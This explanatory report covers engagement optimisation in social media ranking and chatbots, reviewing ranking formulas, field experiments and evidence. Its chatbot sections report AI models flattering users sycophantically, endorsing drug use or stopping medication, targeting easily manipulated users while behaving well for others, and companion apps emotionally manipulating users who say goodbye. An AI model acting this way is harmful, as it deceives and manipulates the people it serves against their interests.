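# Restricting engagement optimisation in AI systems: definitions, substitute objectives, enforcement and trade-offs

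## How feeds and chatbots are optimised for engagement

Engagement optimisation is the practice of building or tuning software so that people use it more. Companies can measure use by clicks, comments, minutes watched or return visits, all of which they can record automatically for every user. Social media feeds are the best-known example, but video sites, news aggregators, online shops and chatbots do it too. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have proposed or passed limits on such systems, often with children in mind. It is difficult to define what a limit forbids because the aim of increasing use can be built into several parts of a system, or exist only in the targets of the company that runs it.

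### How a feed orders its items

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, a report by a working group of academics and industry veterans, divide its work into four stages. The platform removes items that break its rules. From what remains, which can run to billions of items, it gathers candidates that might plausibly interest this user. It gives each candidate a score and sorts by score. Then it adjusts the order for side goals, for instance so that one account does not fill the top of the screen. On X, formerly Twitter, which published much of its code in 2023, the gathering stage produced roughly 1,500 posts per request, about half of them from accounts the user followed, according to Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*

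Most of the dispute about engagement concerns the score. To compute it, machine-learning models that have learned from logs of past behaviour estimate how likely this user is to take each of several actions on this item. LinkedIn's engineers, in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026), list two main kinds: dwelling on a post for longer than a set time, and contributing a like, comment or share. X's current models make about sixty predictions for every post. The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

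S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … = Σ wₖpₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of action k, wₖ is the weight the platform gives that action, and S is the ranking score. The records of behaviour and the predictions made from them are both engagement signals.

To illustrate the sum with invented weights, suppose a like counts 1, a comment 15 and a share 30, and two posts compete for the top of a user's feed.

| Action | Weight | Calm post: probability | Calm post: points | Provocative post: probability | Provocative post: points |
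|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.06 | 0.060 |
| Comment | 15 | 0.005 | 0.075 | 0.02 | 0.300 |
| Share | 30 | 0.002 | 0.060 | 0.008 | 0.240 |
| Score | | | 0.235 | | 0.600 |

The provocative post scores much higher, even though the user is more likely to like the calm one. Subtracting one score from the other shows that the provocative post leads whenever 0.015 times the comment weight plus 0.006 times the share weight exceeds 0.04. If the platform cut both weights to a tenth, making the comment weight 1.5 and the share weight 3, the provocative post would still lead narrowly, 0.114 to 0.1135.

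Dropping comments and shares reverses the order, since 0.10 is greater than 0.06. But a platform that sorts by predicted likes is still optimising for engagement, now measured only by likes.

A real platform, X, has made a similar weight cut. In 2023 it gave a reply a weight of 13.5, against 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In the weights it published in August 2026, a reply had a weight of 5. Li and Gao simulated the 2023 system using posts from the 2024 US election, then switched to the new weights. The order of posts hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.995 between the old and new orders, where 1 would mean no change.

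Real scores also contain negative terms. *Recommended Selves* (2026), an essay on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, reproduces a simplified formula in which a predicted share counts 10 and a predicted comment 3, while the system subtracts 10 times the probability that the item is clickbait and 7 times the probability that it is low-quality news. X subtracts for predicted mutes, blocks and reports. The weight on a report was −234 in August 2026. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walk through the code, explains that this weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will report the post, which is nearly always tiny, and not the number of reports the post has received. Some readers of the code divided 234 by the 0.5 for a like and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A rare action needs a large weight to affect the score noticeably. In the table above,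 shares add less to the calm post's score than likes do, although a share has a weight of 30 and a like has a weight of 1.

A list of published weights is hard to interpret without the probabilities that go with them, and it goes out of date quickly. Mick, who follows each release of X's code, recorded in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" rose in four steps from 43.2 in August 2026 to 55.72 by December.

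Engagement signals differ in what they reveal about the user. Moehring and colleagues ask of each signal whether the action was impulsive or considered, how much effort it took, whether the user stated a preference or the platform inferred it, and how clear its meaning is. Liking a video after two seconds is impulsive and takes almost no effort. Muting a word takes a decision, and its meaning is clear. Comments are harder to interpret, since people comment both on what they love and on what they cannot stand, and even a long comment may be a rant. Another problem is that much of a prediction about a post reflects the user's habits. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Meta engineers on Instagram's feed, found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the predicted chance that a user will like a post and that user's own past rate of liking.

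### How a chatbot learns from raters and users

A chatbot writes its answers rather than ranking existing items, so engagement enters mainly through training. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Human raters then compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Further training adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher on the reward model. After release, the company can also train the chatbot on users' reactions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI also runs A/B tests before a release, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing thumbs ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

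A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is hard to classify. The company logs it as it would a like on a feed, and in that sense it is an engagement signal, but the user gives it to rate the answer. Usage patterns, such as staying another ten minutes, are clearly engagement signals because users don't intend them as ratings.

### The four levels of an engagement objective

An engagement objective is a goal of increasing engagement signals, set at any point in building or tuning a system. It can be set at four levels: the model's training target, the weights in the score, the tests a company uses to decide which version to ship, and the targets the company sets for its staff or itself.

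The training target is the quantity that training pushes a model to predict well or to increase. If a developer trained a chatbot to bring users back the next day, its training target would clearly be engagement. Feeds are less simple, because engineers train a comment predictor to predict comments accurately, and a platform that wanted fewer quarrels could use the same predictor and give predicted comments a negative weight. Li and Gao also distinguish between predicting a reaction, which is forecasting, and weighting it, which is the platform's judgement of what the reaction is worth. A ban on training models with engagement data would therefore also cover models that predict reports and blocks.

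Some systems do not have that dividing line. Moehring and colleagues describe a design in which the platform uses a rule to assign a value to each past action, such as a like or a follow, and trains a neural network to predict the value of showing an item. The judgement about what each action is worth is then part of the training target, so an inspector who asks to see the weights in the ranking formula may find none.

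Where weights do exist, they affect what users do. Chen and colleagues tested a scoring term for sharing posts outside Instagram in a live experiment. Users whose score included the plain prediction of such sharing shared 31% more than users whose score left it out. With a second term, which compares the prediction with the user's own sharing habit, the difference was 59%. Sessions (separate visits to the app) rose by only 0.047% and 0.088%, respectively.

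Chen and colleagues write that Instagram tunes the weights it gives to actions such as shares by Bayesian optimisation, an automated search that tests settings on live users to find those that do best on a few headline metrics. The weights are therefore optimised for whatever those metrics measure.

Instagram approved three of the six additions to its score that the paper studies because they increased sessions in tests, in one case by 0.030%. Its engineers regard sessions as the best available stand-in for daily active users, because opening the app again is a separate act that the ordering of posts cannot easily inflate. Another addition, which predicts whether a user will tap "See more" to ask for similar posts, shipped because users showed more interest in recommended posts, even though time spent on the feed fell by 0.118%. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers found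 the new model in ChatGPT's April 2025 update slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because it got good ratings in A/B tests.

Companies also set targets for engagement. TikTok has had two key metrics, retention and time spent, according to *Better Feeds*. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, which draws on conversations with platform designers and product managers, describes companies that tie promotions and bonuses to growth in engagement, but gives no figures for how common this is. An October 2025 memo at OpenAI set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Such a target need not mention a model or formula. *Ranked Feeds and the Harms They Pose* (Massachi, 2022), a talk by a co-founder of an association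 of platform-safety workers, compares these targets to gravity, because a team that makes a change that does not serve engagement must then stop colleagues who are rewarded for raising engagement from accidentally reversing it.

A system can leave engagement out of its training target and ranking score and still be optimised for it through launch tests. Suppose a news app ranks articles only by a model's estimate of their quality. Its engineers build twenty versions of the model, try each on a sample of readers, and ship the one with the longest visits. After a few years of such choices, the app will favour whichever notion of quality keeps people reading longest. Conversely, a platform whose score includes predicted clicks can still judge its changes by something else. Pinterest, for example, surveys users about whether they find its recommendations inspiring and relevant, and uses the answers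 to evaluate new models before launch.

Even adjustments that look like restraint may serve engagement. Moehring and colleagues note that a platform may break up a run of similar posts because monotony drives users away in the long run. A rule that restricts only the weights would not cover such adjustments, and platforms could still use proxies for engagement, which would make the rule hard to enforce.

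### Personalisation, addictive design and popularity ranking

Public debate often runs engagement objectives together with three neighbouring things, and laws aimed at one can miss the others.

Personalisation means fitting the output to the individual. A feed can do this without an engagement objective, for example by showing only the topics a user has ticked, hiding posts that contain words they have muted and putting the newest items first. Moehring and colleagues object to proposals that would bar platforms from using any user signals, because such a ban would exclude users' explicit instructions as well as their clicks.

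Addictive design covers features likely to cause compulsive or excessive use, such as endless feeds and autoplay. For example, a video app might play videos from the channels a user follows in order of upload, without ever stopping. The order is not designed to increase engagement, but autoplay keeps the user watching. If the company added autoplay because a test showed that it increased minutes watched, it had an engagement objective in its launch tests, and a rule about ranking would not cover that objective.

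Popularity ranking sorts items by what other people have already done. Sill, a news aggregator for the social networks Bluesky and Mastodon, shows each user the links that people in their own network have shared most. Shares are an engagement signal, but Sill doesn't predict what the user will do next, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute treats the share count as a rough stand-in for quality. X's weighted sum, by contrast, uses the probability that the viewer will like a post rather than the number of likes it already has, according to JOPR.

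### From star ratings to "meaningful social interactions"

The first recommenders relied on users' ratings. In the mid-1990s, GroupLens filtered posts on the discussion forum Usenet using ratings that readers could give with a single keystroke, and Netflix began with star ratings. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, the summary of a 2020 workshop of researchers, journalists and platform staff, explains that designers moved away from ratings because it was difficult to get people to rate every post or film, whereas a click takes no extra effort. By the mid-2000s, Google News was choosing stories based on a reader's click history. Later systems added comments and watch time and combined these signals in weighted scores.

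Clicks were an obviously flawed measure because a headline can attract a click and then disappoint the reader, as clickbait does. But engagement still matters, according to the workshop summary, because nobody uses a service that produces none, whether it is funded by advertising, subscriptions or charity. Even public-interest broadcasters such as the BBC base their recommendations mainly on engagement.

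In January 2018 Facebook tried to replace a poor kind of engagement with a better one. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, by Hagey and Horwitz of The Wall Street Journal, describes the change using internal documents. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, announced that product managers would aim to help people interact with friends and family rather than find relevant content. He cited research that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being, and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook. According to internal memos, the company was also worried because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Nobody there could fully explain the decline, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

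Facebook responded with a measure called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and arranged its feed to produce as much of it as possible. A like earned one point. A reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned thirty, with multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had said it would. The decline in comments slowed, and in tests that August the number of daily users mostly improved. The change replaced some engagement signals with others in the score, the tests and the company's target at the same time.

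Facebook's data scientists found signs of trouble within months. In their surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive material was now its most successful. BuzzFeed had traffic to lose, but Facebook's researchers were hearing the same complaint from political parties in several countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new ranking. A team of Facebook data scientists wrote of "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content, such as politics and news".

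These documents are good evidence of what Facebook's staff believed and when, but weaker evidence of how the ranking affected politics, because the political parties were explaining their own conduct and had a reason to blame the platform. Facebook's spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

The staff also proposed fixes, including removing a boost for posts that the system predicted would be reshared in long chains. Researchers had found that false and violent material was especially common in these chains. Facebook removed the boost for civic and health information in the spring of 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, asked to extend the change to other subjects, Zuckerberg was willing to test it, but on a condition that Stepanov relayed to colleagues: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff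 with MSI impact."

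## Whether engagement ranking causes harm

The argument for restricting engagement objectives in feeds has four premises:

1. Engagement departs from what users value.
2. Ranking by engagement shows people more harmful material, or leads them to use a service more than is good for them.
3. The ranking objective causes this, and not just what people post or what users want to see.
4. Removing the objective would help.

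The case for restricting engagement ranking depends on showing that the ranking objective causes harm and that a workable alternative would cause less. A feed may be full of hostile posts because its users want them, in which case changing the objective would not address the cause. Or the objective may do damage, but every workable alternative may do as much. Field experiments give good evidence that ranked feeds change what people see. They give much weaker evidence that switching the ranking off helps, partly because most of them replaced it with something crude, such as a chronological list.

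### Engagement and what users value

Platforms usually infer what users want from what users do, which can be misleading. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party host who sees a guest eat nearly a whole bowl of potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take it away, although a refill would probably have been welcome if the bowl had held salad.

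Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive, while system 2 is reflective and looks ahead, and they treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. The user views items one after another, and system 1 reacts first. An item appeals to system 1 with probability p, which they call the content's "moreishness", and the user then moves on to the next item without thinking about leaving. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. Each item is worth v to system 2 on average, but viewing it means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user stays until an item doesn't appeal to system 1.

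An average session therefore has a wanted part of 1/(1 − q) items and an unwanted part of p/(1 − p) items. Its expected length T and the user's net benefit S are:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, and opens it only if S is positive. The table uses invented values, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
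|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds reflective interest longer | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

A platform that records only session length would record almost the same value for the second and fourth rows, although users gain a great deal in one and almost nothing in the other. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only the moreishness of its content, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit. Any further increase makes the user stop using the platform. The platform in their model aims to make users happy and sells no advertising, so changing a company's incentives would not be enough if it still judged its feed by time spent.

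Tempting content may also be better content. Suppose that, in the same example, v rises steadily from 2 to 3 as p rises from 0 to 1. The user's benefit then grows with engagement until p is about 0.68 and sessions last about 12 items. Beyond that point, it falls, reaching zero when sessions last nearly 30 items. For this reason, Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend removing all tempting content.

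The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how much of a real feed is tempting but of little value to users. It also assumes that users can predict how much they will gain from a visit. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) makes a similar distinction, modelling each item as having some "enrichment" and some "temptation" for a given user, who chooses by a weighted mix of the two.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) finds that users may have to plan far ahead to benefit from training their feeds by skipping what they don't want. In its model, the user's deliberate system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, the impulsive system 1 decides for how long, and the algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will hold people longest. Suppose a user wants calm music while working, worth 10, but also enjoys a favourite singer's distracting songs,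 worth 8 at that moment. Skipping the singer gives up 8 now in the hope of getting 10 later. If enough other users prefer the singer, the user benefits from skipping only if they look more than 10/(10 − 8) = 5 recommendations ahead. If the songs are worth 9.5, the threshold rises to 20. Users who plan less far ahead listen to the songs, and the algorithm keeps recommending the singer.

Shirali also shows that a button for signalling disinterest helps, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. If the singer's songs hold the user twice as long as calm ones and the nuisance of a press is set at 1, the required horizon drops from 5 to 3.5. These results assume that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows their strategies, so real users may find them harder to achieve.

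The opposing case is that engagement, though imperfect, carries a lot of information about what people value. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that experiments consistently find that people with engagement-ranked feeds keep returning at substantially higher rates than people with chronological ones. Return rates are stronger evidence of value than extra time spent, because in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues the reflective system decides whether to return. However, their model leaves out addiction, which could also bring people back. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who estimated that personalised rankings gave consumers substantial gains over a bestseller list, though some gained much more than others. This supports personalisation, which does not require an engagement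 objective.

Economists have often trusted what people choose over what they say they want, because statements may not predict behaviour and respondents may give the answer they think a researcher wants to hear. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* and compare the two kinds of evidence directly. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said of each tweet whether they wanted to see others like it.

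Users rated the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. (A standard deviation, or SD, measures how widely the ratings vary, and researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 SD small.) Twitter's own tests had found that the same ranking made people spend more time on the platform. For political tweets, users rated the ranking's choices 0.18 SD lower than the chronological ones. On this evidence, the engagement ranking conflicts with what users say they value on politics but not across the whole feed, which favours restrictions in particular settings over a general ban.

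### What ranked feeds contain

Milli and colleagues found that the tweets Twitter's ranking selected were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 SD. These tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD. Readers also felt angrier, sadder, more anxious and happier, so the ranking picked more emotional tweets in general, not only unpleasant ones.

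Readers may misjudge a stranger's tone, so the researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets, with similar results. The sample is a greater weakness, because participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than the Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey. About 53% of participants were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of the Twitter users in that survey. Participants also rated twenty tweets one at a time, whereas people using Twitter normally scroll past most of what they see.

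A few months later, after Twitter became X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues collected the first 100 posts that participants would see under each of the platform's two feed settings (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed had a smaller share of posts from news organisations (11% against 27%) and larger shares from political activists (27% against 22%) and entertainment accounts (52% against 42%). Conservative posts gained more from the algorithmic feed than liberal ones did.

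The largest experiment, reported in Kalra's *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), ran on an unnamed TikTok-like platform in India with about 200 million users. The platform replaced the personalised feed with randomly drawn posts for 2 million randomly chosen users, while another 6 million kept the usual feed, which maximises time spent. To measure attacks on India's Muslim minority, Kalra counted political posts as toxic if a Google text classifier scored them as abusive. Over a month, people with the random feed viewed 27% fewer toxic posts and spent 35% less time on the platform.

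Roughly half of that reduction in toxic posts viewed came from people viewing fewer posts overall. The toxic share was 7.7% with the ordinary feed (19 of 247 posts in the month) and about 6.5% with the random feed. Exposure fell by 49%, from 38 toxic posts a month, among users who had previously seen the most toxic material, but rose from 10 to 13 among those who had seen the least. The personalised feed had been showing more toxic posts to people with a record of watching them and fewer to others.

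It is less clear whether the additional use is itself a harm. Kalra treats the 35% drop as a sign that consumers value personalisation, but Kleinberg and colleagues reject this kind of inference from behaviour to value. In the X experiment, switching the algorithm on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and had no significant effect on life satisfaction. The participants' average age was about 50, so that result is a poor guide to teenagers, the group lawmakers worry about most.

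### Ranking, supply and user demand

A ranked feed can be angrier than a chronological one for reasons other than its ranking objective. Users choose whom to follow, publishers choose what to write, and people may simply like anger. Milli and colleagues address some of these explanations. Their baseline is tweets from accounts the user already follows, so choices about whom to follow can't account for all the extra hostility. A deliberate preference for anger is also an unlikely explanation, since users rated the political tweets selected by the ranking lower than those in the baseline.

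Their comparison still changes more than the objective, because Twitter's ranked timeline both reordered posts and added some from accounts the user did not follow. The audit therefore measures the effect of the whole system. Li and Gao's simulation suggests that a rule changing only the ranking weights might undo little of that effect.

*What Can We Learn from the First Studies* (Iyer and Schroeder, 2023) describes internal Facebook experiments that tested this more directly by removing some of the engagement incentives from the company's ranking. Reports of bullying fell, as did views of misinformation and of violent or graphic content. Facebook later reduced the effect of comments and shares on ranking for all content. Iyer worked on these problems at Facebook for more than four years and knows the studies first-hand, but the article gives no effect sizes.

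Kalra's data support the view that users' demand for toxic posts matters a great deal. People with the random feed viewed 27% fewer toxic posts but shared only 20% fewer, because they became 18% more likely to share the toxic posts they saw. Those with the strongest taste for such posts used the platform less and reported spending more time on other apps. A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes, and was precise enough to rule out a change of 5 percentage points. Kalra estimates that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16%.

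That last figure comes from a model, not directly from the experiment. The model also treats users' tastes as fixed, so it can't be used to test whether earlier years of ranking helped form them. David Lazer, who co-authored four studies run with Meta in 2020, made a similar point about demand when he told Fortune (2023) that algorithms work by "making it easier for people to do what they're inclined to do".

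In the experiment on X, however, the algorithm changed what people chose. Gauthier and colleagues recruited active US users in the summer of 2023, of whom about 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions. They gave issues such as immigration and crime 0.11 standard deviations more priority than those who stayed on the chronological feed. Of those who switched, 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Negative views of Ukraine's president were 7.4 percentage points more common among those who switched. Party identification and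 hostility between parties did not change.

These users had also begun to follow different accounts. By the end, about 12% followed a conservative account, compared with 8% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. When the researchers reconstructed the chronological feeds that both groups would now see, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the switchers' feeds. The algorithm had influenced whom users followed, so their lists of followed accounts did not reflect only their own demand. Any study that uses such a list as its neutral baseline, as the Twitter audit does, will tend to underestimate the long-term effect of ranking.

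None of this establishes that an engagement objective caused the shift to the right. Gauthier and colleagues tested X's feed as X built it, and they note that the effects depend on the owner's preferences. An earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company, which weakens the case that his preferences explain the whole effect. Nobody outside the company has yet separated the effect of optimising for engagement from the effects of the algorithm's other design choices.

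### Switching the ranking off

The best-known test of removing engagement ranking took place during the 2020 US election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to give consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months, while a comparison group kept the usual ranking. People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, which rose by 68.8% on Facebook. Uncivil posts became rarer on Facebook, and hateful and intolerant content fell by almost half, according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*. The change had no significant effect on polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

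Companion experiments had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. Those users saw less uncivil language, but none of eight attitude measures changed. In another experiment, researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary by CSMaP, a New York University research centre. Participants also knew less about the news, and their political attitudes stayed the same.

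On X, too, people's attitudes changed little when they moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one. Judging by data on which accounts they followed, this may be because people who start following activist accounts through the algorithm still see those accounts' posts after switching it off. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this also helps explain the null results at Meta. However, the two groups on X had chosen different feeds before the experiment and may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Reweighting the sample to match on age, education and other recorded traits did not remove the asymmetry between switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

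The null results are evidence against the claim that a feed makes people markedly more partisan within weeks and that turning it off reverses this. They are much weaker evidence about longer periods. Iyer and Schroeder point out that attitudes on subjects people care about are fairly stable and rarely respond when only one source of information changes for a short time. An internal Facebook study with a larger sample than the election experiments also found no effect of large ranking changes on general well-being, and recommended asking people about specific bad experiences instead. Averages can also hide effects on a small number of extreme or vulnerable users.

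Effects on publishers are even harder to detect, because these experiments change the feeds of scattered individuals, while the friends, politicians and newspapers around them still post for an audience selected by engagement ranking. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of political posts would be hostile if no platform ranked by engagement. Publishers seeking reach raise this to 30%, and the ranking then selects posts so that users see 35%. Someone moved to a chronological feed would still see 30%, so the experiment would show a difference of 5 percentage points, when the full effect of engagement ranking is 15. In the Indian study, only 1% of users had the random feed, so creators had no reason to change what they made. Kalra regards this as a strength because it isolates how users respond, but it also means the study could not detect any effect on what creators made.

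The fact that experiments cannot measure an effect is not evidence that the effect is large. The evidence for an effect on publishers is mainly testimony, such as the complaints Facebook received from BuzzFeed and political parties in 2018. Iyer and Schroeder think the long-run effect is probably real, but they concede that no one can randomly assign whole communities to use or avoid a platform for years, and that reasonable people can disagree.

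### Why a chronological feed is a poor test

A chronological feed removes more than the engagement objective. Meta's ranking also demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation, and sorting by time removes that protection too, which is probably why untrustworthy content rose. Sorting by time also favours accounts that post most often. Iyer and Schroeder recall a bug that showed Facebook users every post made to any page they followed, and argue that results depend heavily on which posts are eligible for the feed. A feed made up only of friends' original posts would probably behave differently.

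The comparison group can also be unusual. Meta temporarily changed its ranking around the 2020 election, and by one later estimate the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources in the algorithmic feed fell by about 24%. Some of the difference that Guess and colleagues measured may reflect those emergency settings rather than Facebook's normal ranking.

A random feed is also a poor stand-in for a sensible objective. Users leave it because nothing in it is chosen to suit them, so the drop in usage that Kalra found doesn't measure the effect of ranking by something other than engagement.

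Milli and colleagues tried a more plausible substitute, a timeline of the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see out of roughly twenty they had rated. Compared with Twitter's ranking, it contained less anger, less partisanship and less hostility between parties. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards either side, the timeline became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. These timelines were simulated from a very small pool of tweets, half of them chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking, and nobody used them.

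Researchers have since tested other rankings on real users without asking the platforms for permission. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an experiment on 1,256 US users of X that reordered posts as they arrived in the browser. Moving posts that expressed partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes up or down changed how people felt about the other party, which had not changed in the chronological-feed experiments. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a similar browser extension to compare several alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, with 9,386 people who kept it installed for at least a week.

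## Engagement objectives in chatbots and AI companions

A chatbot writes a new reply for each person, so a developer who rewards it for engagement may get whatever wording keeps that person talking. An AI companion, a chatbot designed to simulate a continuing personal relationship, can also give its user a reason to return that has little to do with any one message.

The evidence on chatbots also differs from the evidence on feeds. Researchers can compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, although that is a crude baseline. A chatbot isn't usable without its training, so researchers compare one reply or one trained version with another.

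Some users are very young. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% said they used general-purpose generative AI at least weekly, while the figure based on parents' estimates was 26%. Of the users in that age group, 14% said they confided in it.

### Three ways a chatbot comes to pursue engagement

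The simplest way to optimise a chatbot for engagement is to reward engagement directly. Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, described its use of this approach in 2023. For each turn of a conversation, a language model wrote several candidate replies. A second model, trained on signs of engagement such as whether users kept talking, scored the candidates, and the app sent the one with the highest score. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. The method resembles the ranking of posts in a feed, except that the candidates are written in response to the user's message.

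Training on user approval can have a similar result. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, so training on their ratings encourages sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests. Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful encouragement. One of these users was a taxi driver trying to give up methamphetamine. California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), an analysis of a chatbot bill, quotes a model's reply telling him that he needed "a small hit of meth to get through this week".

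When only 2% of the simulated users could be manipulated in this way, the models learned to recognise them from their messages and behaved properly with everyone else. Testers who averaged a chatbot's results over ordinary users would therefore miss the problem. Real people, however, may be less consistent than simulated users in what they reward.

Approval and engagement also reinforce each other. *SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later California bill, describes a Stanford study in which chatbots endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal conduct by users 49% more often than people recruited online did. After a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were less willing to take responsibility for a quarrel and more convinced that they had been right. They also trusted such chatbots more and were more eager to use them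 again. A company could therefore increase return visits by training on ratings, even if it never trains on the visits themselves.

The third way is to choose between finished versions by how people use them. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, combined this method with the new reward for thumbs-up clicks. The updated model replied "I am so proud of you" to a user who reported having stopped their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update after four days. It said the new reward had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that none of its pre-launch evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. This is the company's explanation of its own mistake, and it doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up reward and how much from the other changes in the update.

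### What companions do when a user says goodbye

The best evidence on commercial companions concerns the moment when a user says goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They did so in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations on the wellness app Flourish and 23.2% of 2,650 on the older chatbot Cleverbot. The share passed 50% in the longest conversations, so tactics triggered by a farewell mostly reach the heaviest users.

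The researchers then audited six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and said it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times per app and classified the companion's last reply. In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies contained at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which is owned by a public benefit corporation, had no manipulative replies.

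In an experiment to measure the effect, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Extra words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Hints at something still to say | 97.8 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
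| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63.3 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Demands an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 43.1 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 41.7 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

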